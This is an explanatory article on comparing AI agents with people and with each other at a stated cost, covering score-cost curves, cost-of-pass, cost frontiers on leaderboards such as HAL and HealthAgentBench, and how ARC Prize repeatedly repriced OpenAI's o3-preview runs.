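# Comparing AI agents with human experts and with each other at a stated cost

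## What it means to compare performance at a stated cost

Cost-controlled evaluation means reporting both how well an AI agent does a task and what it cost to run. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running code, opening files or searching the web, without a person directing each step. Agents often do better when the operator lets them work longer or start again, so a score depends on how much the operator spends as well as on the model. Two laboratories can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake, and a system can move up a ranking because its developer paid for more attempts.

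*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of why cost matters when comparing agents. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, simple baselines, such as calling the same model several times, did better than elaborate agent designs and cost much less. The paper concluded that every evaluation of agents must control for cost.

### What an agent's running cost consists of

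Language models read and write text in units called tokens. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, at one rate for input (the text a model reads) and another for output (the text it writes). Many models also write reasoning tokens before they answer, which the customer does not see but pays for as output. Cached input, which the provider can reuse from an earlier request, often has a lower price.

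Rates differ widely between types of token. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input. A hypothetical run with 2 million input tokens, 96% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens would cost about $3: $0.64 for the fresh input, $0.38 for the cached input and $2.00 for the output. Without the cache, the same run would cost $18.

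Input accumulates because of the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In each round, the scaffold sends the model the task and the record of everything so far, the model replies with an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the record. The model therefore rereads a growing transcript. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software issues and measured about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as in single-round questions about code. They say input accounts for most of the cost even with caching. By contrast, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the spending in 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3. Nearly all the input in those runs came from the cache. Smékal warns that the percentages depend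 on the price list and the cache, and do not carry over to other models.

The scaffold also affects the score, so any score or cost describes a model and a scaffold together. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, MiMo-V2.5, in five scaffolds on the same 410 data-analysis tasks. The model solved between 31% and 46% of them, depending on the scaffold.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Evaluators usually limit it with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens an agent may use on one task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two ways of using a budget. The agent can make one long run, which gives it room to find and fix its mistakes, or several separate attempts, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

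Running an agent k times and keeping the best result (best-of-k) works only if somebody can tell which result is best. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as they increased the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. Where there was no automatic check, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

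### Score-cost curves

In July 2026 METR published a list of capability metrics and described them all as readings of two curves. The agent's curve, s_A(x), gives the score an agent reaches for an expenditure of x, and the human curve, s_H(x), gives the score a person reaches for the same expenditure. The score may be the share of tasks solved, the probability of solving one task, or a quantity such as the speed of a program. Expenditure may be measured in dollars, tokens or hours, but comparing agents with people requires a unit that fits both, and dollars are the natural choice. METR usually draws the agent's curve flattening sooner than the human curve, and believes this is accurate for most tasks today.

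In most published results, the evaluator picks a budget, say $10, and reports the score at that spending, s_A($10). This is enough if the curve has flattened by then. If the curve is still rising, the score depends on the budget the evaluator happened to pick.

An evaluator can also fix a target score and report the smallest spending x at which s_A(x) reaches it. Studies of falling prices use this measure. It has no finite value for an agent that cannot reach the target, so it does not capture the progress made when a new model does something its predecessor could not do at any price.

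Human-relative cost at a fixed score also uses the second curve. It is x_H / x_A, where x_H is the budget a person needs to reach the target and x_A is the budget the agent needs. Unlike several other comparisons, it stays informative even when agents beat people at every budget. Some studies instead report the cost ratio, which divides the agent's cost by the person's pay, so a low value favours the agent.

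METR's other metrics suit particular shapes of curve or particular purposes:

- The score at a practical plateau is the score where the curve becomes nearly flat. Some curves never do.
- Returns to expenditure measure the slope, for example the points gained for each tenfold increase in spending.
- An expenditure-adjusted score subtracts the cost from the value of the result, so the evaluator must first state what a point is worth.
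- A time horizon translates an agent's performance into human working time, usually the length of task that the agent completes half the time. A continuous version looks up how much effort a person would need to match the agent's exact score.
- The human-relative saving is the largest gap, over all budgets, between what a person would charge for the agent's score and what the agent costs.
- The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human given the same money.

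Running an agent once on many tasks and plotting score against spending is not a reliable way to measure the effect of a bigger budget. Hard tasks take more tokens and still fail more often, so the plot can slope down even if a bigger budget helps on every task. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) avoids this problem by running five models on every task at each of four budgets, $1, $5, $10 and $50, and comparing each task's results across budgets. Repeated runs at a single budget don't measure the effect either. Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same agent on the same problem by cost and found that accuracy rose a little above the cheapest run and then levelled off. The most expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same files. Because these runs only happened to go on for long, they give little evidence of what an agent would do with a larger budget. METR adds that agents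 and people should both know their budget in advance, since someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day.

To compare many systems at once, evaluators plot each system's score against its cost and look for the cost frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. A buyer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose any other system.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) instead combines score and cost into one figure by dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. An agent that succeeds with probability R needs 1/R independent attempts on average, so if each attempt costs C, the expected cost of a correct answer is C/R. If R is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite. The paper also defines a frontier version, which is the lowest cost for each problem among all available models and a human expert.

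### An example with two agents

Suppose agent A costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while agent B costs $12 and succeeds 80% of the time. B scores twice as high on a leaderboard that allows one attempt and leaves out cost. But A has the lower cost-of-pass (cost per attempt divided by success rate), at $5 compared with $15 for B.

Now suppose that each task comes with a free and reliable test, and that A's attempts are independent. The chance that six attempts all fail is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5%, so A succeeds about 95% of the time for $12, the price of one attempt by B. An operator who stops at the first success would spend $4.77 on average.

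All this rests on what the 40% means. A may have a 40% chance on every task, or it may solve 40% of the tasks every time and the other 60% never. A single run per task cannot tell these cases apart, but the curves differ completely:

| Most spent per task | A, with a 40% chance on every task | A, if it can never solve 60% of the tasks | B, with an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
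| $4 | 64% | 40% | 0% |
| $8 | 87% | 40% | 0% |
| $12 | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| $24 | 99.8% | 40% | 96% |

If A can never solve 60% of the tasks, the extra attempts add nothing, but the operator still pays for them because it does not know which tasks are hopeless. With up to six attempts per task, A costs an average of $8 per task, or $20 per task solved, so B is now cheaper at $15.

Real agents fall between these cases, which is a reason to run them several times on each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses five runs and measures reach and reliability separately. Reach is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least two runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach.

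The assumption that testing is free matters as much as the assumption that attempts are independent. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of c dollars, the cost-of-pass becomes (2 + c)/0.4 for A and (12 + c)/0.8 for B, even when A has a 40% chance on every task. The two are equal at c = $8, which pays for eight minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If checking takes longer than that, B is cheaper per success, although each of its attempts costs six times as much to run.

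Erol and colleagues give an extreme case of the same problem. They had a small model answer GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at random. Its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine entry, which includes paying an expert wherever the expert is cheaper. Random guessing eventually gets every question right, so the formula never adds the cost of an expert. But nobody could use the guesses without already knowing which answers are correct.

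### What to count on each side

The obvious cost of using an agent is inference, the charge for running the model. METR argues that x should ideally include all costs, among them the cost of running experiments. That covers the hardware on which an agent trains a network or times a program. The total should also include failed attempts, which can be expensive. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that all eight models failed than on tasks that all eight solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens. Checking and fees for outside tools also belong in the total, though Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave these out.

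Wages are usually the largest cost of human work, but an evaluator should also count hardware and the hours spent on failed ideas. If a programmer takes three hours per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs six hours' pay on average. Erol and colleagues instead assume that a qualified expert is almost always right, which may understate the cost of human work on hard problems.

Wages also vary by country, so the expected cost of a correct answer can change even when the model stays the same. Replacing the original pay estimates with Indian ones lowered that cost from $2.03 to $0.49 on AIME, an American mathematics competition, for OpenAI's o3-mini with an expert as the alternative.

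Including the cost of computing for experiments can greatly change a comparison. Suppose a person earns $100 for a research task, an agent uses $5 of inference, and each needs $900 of computing for experiments. The agent costs 5% as much as the person if we count only labour, but about 90% as much if we count everything. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which costs are included.

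### Why dollars, tokens and hours can disagree

Li and colleagues report that, in one scaffold, Grok 4.5 solved 66.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol used 74% fewer tokens and 39% less time, but it cost $0.200 a task, compared with $0.169 for Grok 4.5. Both models are on the frontier when score is compared against tokens or time. GPT-5.6 Sol is not on the frontier when score is compared against dollars, because Grok 4.5 scored higher and cost less.

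Differences in price per token can outweigh all other differences between models. In *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a test of software migration, two low-priced open-weight Qwen models come close to their final success rates of around 90% with a limit of $0.10 per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 stays below 20%. But a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run because, as OpenAI points out, models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and write different amounts of output or reasoning.

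Token counts are a poor common unit for comparing models from different companies. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of scientific workflows, records from 2.2 to 13.7 million input tokens per task, but cautions that providers' tokenizers, caching and reporting differ too much for these counts to measure hardware efficiency. Even a dollar budget may be applied as a token limit. *APEX-Accounting* converts its dollar limits into token limits by assuming that 90% of tokens are input and 10% output, so a model with a different mix gets somewhat more or less than the stated budget.

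Comparing hours is also complicated, because customers can buy speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. Six attempts by agent A can run in parallel, so they cost six times as much as one but can take hardly any longer. The comparison also depends on whether it uses the median or the mean. In *FrontierChallenge*, GPT-5.6 Terra at its maximum setting has a longer median time than GPT-5.6 Sol (14.0 minutes against 7.8) but a slightly shorter mean, because fewer of its runs take very long.

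### Two purposes, two budgets

Someone deciding whether to buy an agent needs to know how well it performs at costs close to what they would otherwise pay for the work. Kapoor and colleagues call evaluation for this purpose downstream evaluation, and argue that it should measure cost in dollars rather than proxies such as model size. The buyer also has to pay for checking the agent's work, and may care a great deal about reliability. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% nobody has to look for failures.

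Someone assessing risk wants to know what the agent could do for a person or organisation willing to spend heavily, so a budget that suits a buyer is too small. If the score is still rising with spending when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets also matter for risk, because they indicate what people with few resources could misuse, and falling prices let those people afford more capabilities.

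The choice between the two agents above depends on the cost of checking their attempts. If a person must spend twenty minutes checking each one, a buyer should prefer B. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may not have this cost, since a successful break-in shows that the attempt worked. If each attempt by A has a 40% chance of success against every target, spending $24 on repeated attempts makes success nearly certain, provided that failed attempts raise no alarm. If A can't break into 60% of the targets at all, no amount of spending helps against those. The assessor has to find out which case holds to interpret the 40% figure.

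## Leaderboards that report what an agent costs

In early 2024, papers on new AI agents gave accuracy as their main result and usually left out cost. *AI Agents That Matter* supplied the missing HumanEval costs for three published agents, LDB, Reflexion and LATS. The researchers ran each agent five times on the 164 problems and added up the charges for calling the models. All three agents test the code they write and try again if it fails. LDB debugs the program, Reflexion has the model reflect on its mistake first, and LATS explores several alternative solutions.

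The researchers compared these designs with three much simpler baselines:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests that come with the problem.
- Warming does the same, but raises the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied, from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails the example tests.

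| Agent | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, called once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming, with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry, with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming did as well as LDB, within the variation between runs, for about 40% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Warming cost 52 cents more than a single call of GPT-4 and solved about six more problems.

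HumanEval suits retrying because the example tests are free, but they are an imperfect check. Escalation solved fewer problems than GPT-4 alone because code from the cheaper models sometimes passed the example tests, which ended the search, and then failed the hidden tests used for scoring. The researchers left open whether planning and debugging help on harder work, such as fixing issues in real software.

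Their argument against ranking by accuracy alone also applies beyond HumanEval. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If retrying can raise a score that far, a reader of an accuracy ranking can't tell whether a new agent leads because of its design or its budget. They therefore ask even researchers who don't care about cost to control for it.

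### Designing for cost, and measuring the right cost

*AI Agents That Matter* also proposed optimizing accuracy and cost together. An agent has a fixed cost, which the developer pays once to tune its prompts, and a variable cost, which recurs with every task. The researchers tested this approach on HotPotQA, where an agent must find all the Wikipedia documents needed to answer a question. DSPy, a tool that tunes prompts automatically, improved accuracy by putting up to eight worked examples in each prompt, but processing those examples adds to the cost of every task. The researchers instead searched for prompts that kept accuracy high with fewer example tokens.

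With GPT-3.5, this cut the variable cost by 53%, to about 17 cents per hundred questions, at similar accuracy. With Llama-3-70B, it cut the variable cost by 41%, and accuracy fell from about 62% to 60%. The search cost $2.71 for one model and $3.84 for the other, and the savings covered that after about 1,350 questions.

A cost figure can mislead if the benchmark doesn't use the agent the way people will. NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, has a model read a whole novel and then answer all the questions about it at once. In that setup, retrieval (finding the relevant passages and giving the model only those) costs half as much as reading the whole novel. But readers tend to ask one question at a time, so a model without retrieval would have to read the novel again each time. When tested that way, retrieval was about as accurate as reading the whole novel and cost less than a twentieth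 as much.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Many of the same researchers then built HAL, a leaderboard with cost as a standard column, which they describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). HAL runs every agent through the same software and logs each call to a model. The researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, with more than one scaffold on some benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, because it would have cost an estimated $20,000.

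HAL draws two cost frontiers for each benchmark, one in dollars and one in tokens. It joins the points with straight lines because a buyer can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another and get a result in between. On average, less than a third of the models were on the dollar frontier. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model per token, was on the dollar frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it ran on and on the token frontier for three. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token, was on the dollar frontier for seven of nine. The cheapest system is usually on the frontier because no other system costs less, so this doesn't mean that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored well.

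Kapoor and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy was equal or lower with high effort. The paper's abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result is little evidence about the effect of large token budgets. It does show that a buyer should not assume a higher setting is worth its price.

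According to the paper, scaffolds lead to drastic differences in cost. In its example from Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored two points lower. However, the two systems also use different models, so the ninefold difference in cost cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

Princeton University's *HAL* website now reports 26,597 attempts. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the top entries are models from 2025. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's o3 with tools and the smaller o4-mini without them share first place at 9.2%, but o3 cost $111.11 and o4-mini cost $1.74. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8% for $87.16. The best entry with the older scaffold,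 which used Claude Opus 4.1, had scored 51.1% for $412.42. After the team corrected the grading by hand, the Claude Opus 4.5 score rose to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

### Uncertain scores and uncertain costs

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) used HAL's published logs to check both columns. It first tested each step up a cost frontier, from one system to the next more expensive one. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of 35 steps brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

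Small benchmarks are much of the reason. Suppose two agents disagree on six tasks and the same agent wins all six. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With five tasks, it would occur about 6% of the time. HAL's software benchmark has 48 usable tasks, so six tasks are 12.5 percentage points, and the test can never confirm a smaller gap. Even a larger gap may not be significant. The leading system there cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a system that cost $34.16, but Srinivasan and Menzies found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. They stress that this does not prove the systems are equal.

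The published costs were also unreliable. Recalculating them from token counts changed them by a factor of up to 11.7. In the worst case, HAL listed $489.29 for a run that cost $41.76 once cached input was priced correctly. *AI Agents That Matter* had asked evaluators to publish token counts so that readers could update costs as prices change, but the counts are just as useful for catching mistakes.

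A team can choose an agent without testing every candidate in full. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated successive halving, which spends a little on every candidate, drops the worse half and repeats. On the software benchmark, this method usually found an affordable agent that was statistically tied with the best one, at 6.6% of the cost of full testing. The simulation assumed that the team knew each task's cost in advance, and the advantage shrank without that knowledge.

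### The cost of one more success

Leaderboards now commonly report cost. The ARC Prize leaderboard has a cost column, Arena has added cost per task and a cost frontier to its public ranking of agents, and *The Open Agent Leaderboard* compares whole agent systems on quality and cost. Readers still have to decide how to weigh cost against performance.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAgentBench*, gave six agents one attempt at each of 75 healthcare tasks, such as correcting X-ray reports and finding errors in patient databases. Three were on the cost frontier:

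| Agent | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | $119.65 | $3.86 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | $136.15 | $3.58 | $2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | $353.89 | $8.23 | $43.55 |

The last column divides the extra spending by the extra successes, compared with the row above. Sonnet 5.5 solved seven more tasks than GPT-6 Sol for another $16.50, so it is a better buy even though its total is higher. Opus 5.5 solved five more than Sonnet 5.5 for another $217.74. Each of those five cost about $44, far more than Opus 5.5's average of $8.23 per success. Paying for Opus 5.5 makes sense if a solved task is worth more than $44, for instance because a person would charge more to do it.

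These figures leave out judge models, infrastructure, discarded attempts and human review. If a person has to check every result, both agents need 75 checks, so the cost of an additional success stays at $44. The gap between the two agents' cost per success narrows, and it closes when a check costs about $20.

The gap between the average cost per solved task and the cost of each additional solved task can be much wider on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $19 per solved task and about $285 for the full benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per solved task and about $30,581 in total. By these figures, GPT-6 Astra solved about 21 more tasks than hy4, at roughly $1,400 for each additional task.

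A more expensive agent does not always solve more tasks. On the 555 business-software tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 448 for $4.77. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 464 for $16.12, an extra 71 cents for each additional task. Claude Opus 5 cost $191.00 and solved 459, five fewer than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Best-of-three scores and the cost of one run

A score and a cost in the same table do not always describe the same amount of work. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours. In each task, the agent improves a deliberately weak solution, and an automatic verifier scores the result from 0 to 1 with an expert's solution as a reference. Each model ran each task three times. The paper's cost discussion pairs the best score of the three runs with the average cost of one run, so the last column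 below multiplies that cost by three.

| Model | Average score | Best-of-three score | Cost of one run | Cost of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | $89.90 | $269.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | $16.50 | $49.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 0.68 | 0.757 | $33.00 | $99.00 |

The best of three GPT-5.5 runs scores higher than an average Opus 4.7 run, and the three runs together cost 55% as much. This relies on the verifier to pick out the best run. Whether GLM-5.2 is worth considering also depends on the statistic used. It costs more than GPT-5.5 but has a higher average score, so a buyer might reasonably choose it, whereas GPT-5.5 is both better and cheaper when the two are compared by best-of-three score.

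The dollar amounts are probably too high, because the researchers priced all input without cache discounts and agents reread most of their input. The averages also depend on the scaffold. All the models ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. GPT-5.5 gave steadier results in its native scaffold, though its best scores hardly changed.

### Why a price list does not give the cost of a task

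In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play 20 new text games with hidden rules, repeating each game so that the agents could learn from experience. Kimi K3 cost less per game than Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold, OpenCode, although its input and output tokens are both more expensive. Kimi K3 used an average of 0.56 million tokens per game, compared with 0.73 million for Claude Sonnet 5, and had a higher peak score (68.5 against 55.9).

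Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found a more extreme case in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, were statistically tied on accuracy. Among the four whose costs could be compared at list prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token.

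In *Learn2Play Bench*, changing the scaffold from OpenCode to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's peak score from 74.5 to 81.8 and lowered its cost. With Kimi K3, OpenCode scored higher and used 56% fewer input tokens than a scaffold that put the full record of earlier games into the prompt. It used fewer tokens because it can carry out several moves from one reply and removes repeated feedback from the record, while the other scaffold calls the model for every move and resends the earlier games each time.

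### Tasks the cheaper agent may never solve

A low average cost per success can hide a kind of task that the cheaper agent cannot do at all. Someone who needs that kind of task gets no benefit from the agent's low cost on everything else. HealthAgentBench gives results by category, which makes it possible to look for such cases:

| Category | Tasks | Sonnet 5.5: solved, cost | Opus 5.5: solved, cost |
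|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing patient databases for errors | 8 | 1, $18 | 4, $31 |
| Clinical calculations | 6 | 5, $25 | 6, $23 |
| Predicting cancer survival | 5 | 4, $4 | 5, $5 |
| Questions about MRI scans | 10 | 1, $41 | 2, $146 |
| Selecting slides that contain tumours | 10 | 6, $26 | 5, $103 |
| Four other categories | 36 | 21, $23 | 21, $47 |

The objection seems to hold for database audits. Sonnet 5.5 cost $18 per success on them and Opus 5.5 less than $8, although Sonnet cost less per success on the whole benchmark. The overall figures would badly mislead someone who only needs audits.

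The table also shows that more than four-fifths of the extra spending on Opus 5.5 went on MRI scans and tumour slides, where the two agents solved seven tasks each. A buyer could use Opus 5.5 for the first three categories and Sonnet 5.5 for the rest. On these results, that combination solves 43 tasks, as many as Opus 5.5 alone, for about $149 instead of $354. The five additional successes then cost about $2.50 each instead of $44.

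But this split was chosen after the results were known, and it needs a test on new tasks because the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even if Opus 5.5 solved every audit that Sonnet 5.5 did, plus three more, one of two equally good agents would win all three of those extra audits a quarter of the time. The five-task lead on the whole benchmark is not statistically significant either, no matter which tasks each agent solved.

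With only one attempt per task, it is also unclear whether Sonnet 5.5 could solve any of the seven audits it failed. *Beyond Final Scores* provides better evidence on whether retries help, because it gave each model three attempts per task. Across all 36 tasks, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on average scores and about half that, 0.122, on best-of-three scores. On the four tasks that involved programming graphics chips, extra attempts did not help the weakest model catch up, as the gap was 0.403 on average scores and 0.414 on best-of-three scores. Price was a poor guide to which model would do best on those four tasks. GPT-5.5 had a higher best-of-three score than Opus 4.7, which cost more than five times as much per run across the benchmark.

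## The ARC Prize and the cost of OpenAI's o3 runs

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a puzzle benchmark and an annual contest, began requiring a cost to be reported with every score in December 2024. It had just tested o3-preview, an unreleased OpenAI model, at two very different levels of spending. The foundation has since priced those runs three times, using rates that differed by up to a factor of ten, although the answers and token counts stayed the same.

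### The puzzles

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, published the first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and the test taker gets two attempts at each answer (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

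According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% on these puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. Yet simple programs that searched through possible solutions by brute force could reach up to 50%, so a high score could come from a lot of computing with very little insight.

### The December 2024 test

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on 100 semi-private tasks, which it does not publish, and on 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, it used a low-compute setting, in which the model made 6 complete attempts (samples) per task, and a high-compute setting, in which the model made 1,024.

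| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 minutes |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 minutes |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | – |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | – |

The public leaderboard had a spending limit of $10,000. The low-compute run stayed within it, so its score of 75.7% took first place. ARC Prize estimated that the high-compute run used about 172 times as much computation, and it went far over the limit. That ratio holds only for the semi-private tasks; on the public tasks, the high-compute run used about 86 times as many tokens as the low-compute run.

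The score of 87.5% counts only answers the system submitted. The rules allow two answers per test grid, so the system had to choose among its 1,024 samples without seeing the solution. OpenAI did not explain how the system chose. ARC Prize guessed that the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them.

OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks. These tasks exist to teach test takers the basic ideas, and the semi-private tasks follow other rules, so training on them was not cheating. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

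The foundation had paid people roughly $5 per task, less than o3-preview cost even at its low setting. It still called the result a genuine breakthrough and denied that brute force explained it, arguing that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to such scores. The test did not include GPT-4 with 1,024 samples, so it provides no direct evidence for that claim. Results from the foundation's first contest give the claim some support, because a larger computing budget had improved scores little before o3-preview. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, and that scores on the public leaderboard kept about the same pace, even though it allowed 1,000 times the computing budget and the use of large commercial models.

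After the test, ARC Prize had two scores for one model and no reason to call either the true one, so it made efficiency a required metric. It chose cost as a first proxy and said the industry would still have to work out which measure tracks efficiency best.

### Three prices for the same runs

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from another model's price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure for the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks as $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, so the rate was about $60 per million. ARC Prize did not at first give a cost for the high-compute runs, but at the same rate the run on the semi-private tasks would have cost about $3,400 per task.

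On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating the cost of the o3 runs from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Its results table still has one figure from this period, $66,772 for the same 111 million tokens, which is about $600 per million tokens and ten times the original cost. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, the estimate for the high-compute setting rose from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000 per task. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, told TechCrunch that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute used, but that its price was still a proxy.

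In December 2025, ARC Prize changed the price again, to $80 per million tokens, which is what OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The table below shows the semi-private token counts multiplied by each price.

| Price per million tokens | Low compute, per task | High compute, per task | High compute, relative to a person's $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 | 684 times |
| $600 (March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 | 6,840 times |
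| $80 (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 | 912 times |

A person was cheaper than o3 at all three assumed prices, even when o3 ran at the low-compute setting, but the size of the gap depended on the price. Whether o3 qualified for the leaderboard also depended on it. The low-compute run had taken first place under a $10,000 limit, but at $600 per million tokens it would have cost about $20,000.

In its March revision, ARC Prize replaced one guess about o3's future price with another, without measuring anything new. News coverage treated the revision as a discovery about the model. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) described o3 as far more expensive than first thought. Nine months later, ARC Prize withdrew most of the increase.

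There was also reason to doubt the o1-pro price from the start. The 5.7 billion tokens already cover all 1,024 samples, at about 56,000 tokens each. If o1-pro's price per token was high because OpenAI did extra work for each token it billed, applying that price to o3-preview may have counted the extra work twice.

The results table now mixes two token prices. It still lists the low-compute run on public tasks at $167 per task, although those tasks cost about $22 each at $80 per million tokens. Because it lists the same setting on semi-private tasks at $26, a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the public tasks were six times as expensive.

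At the latest price, the high-compute run on the semi-private tasks cost about $453,000 more than the low-compute run and solved about 12 more tasks. Each additional solved task cost about $38,000, far above the average of $5,200 per solved task. These figures are retail token prices, which exclude training and don't measure what OpenAI itself spent on the computing.

### The o3 that customers could buy

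OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, along with the smaller o4-mini. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives both models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format.

| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| o4-mini, medium | 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |
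| o4-mini, low | 21% | 1.6% | $0.05 |

The released o3 scored 53%, well below o3-preview's 75.7%. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model. It was smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI tasks. The company also said that customers could not buy the amount of test-time compute that o3-preview had used. Because the models also differed in size and training, the drop in score does not isolate the effect of a smaller budget.

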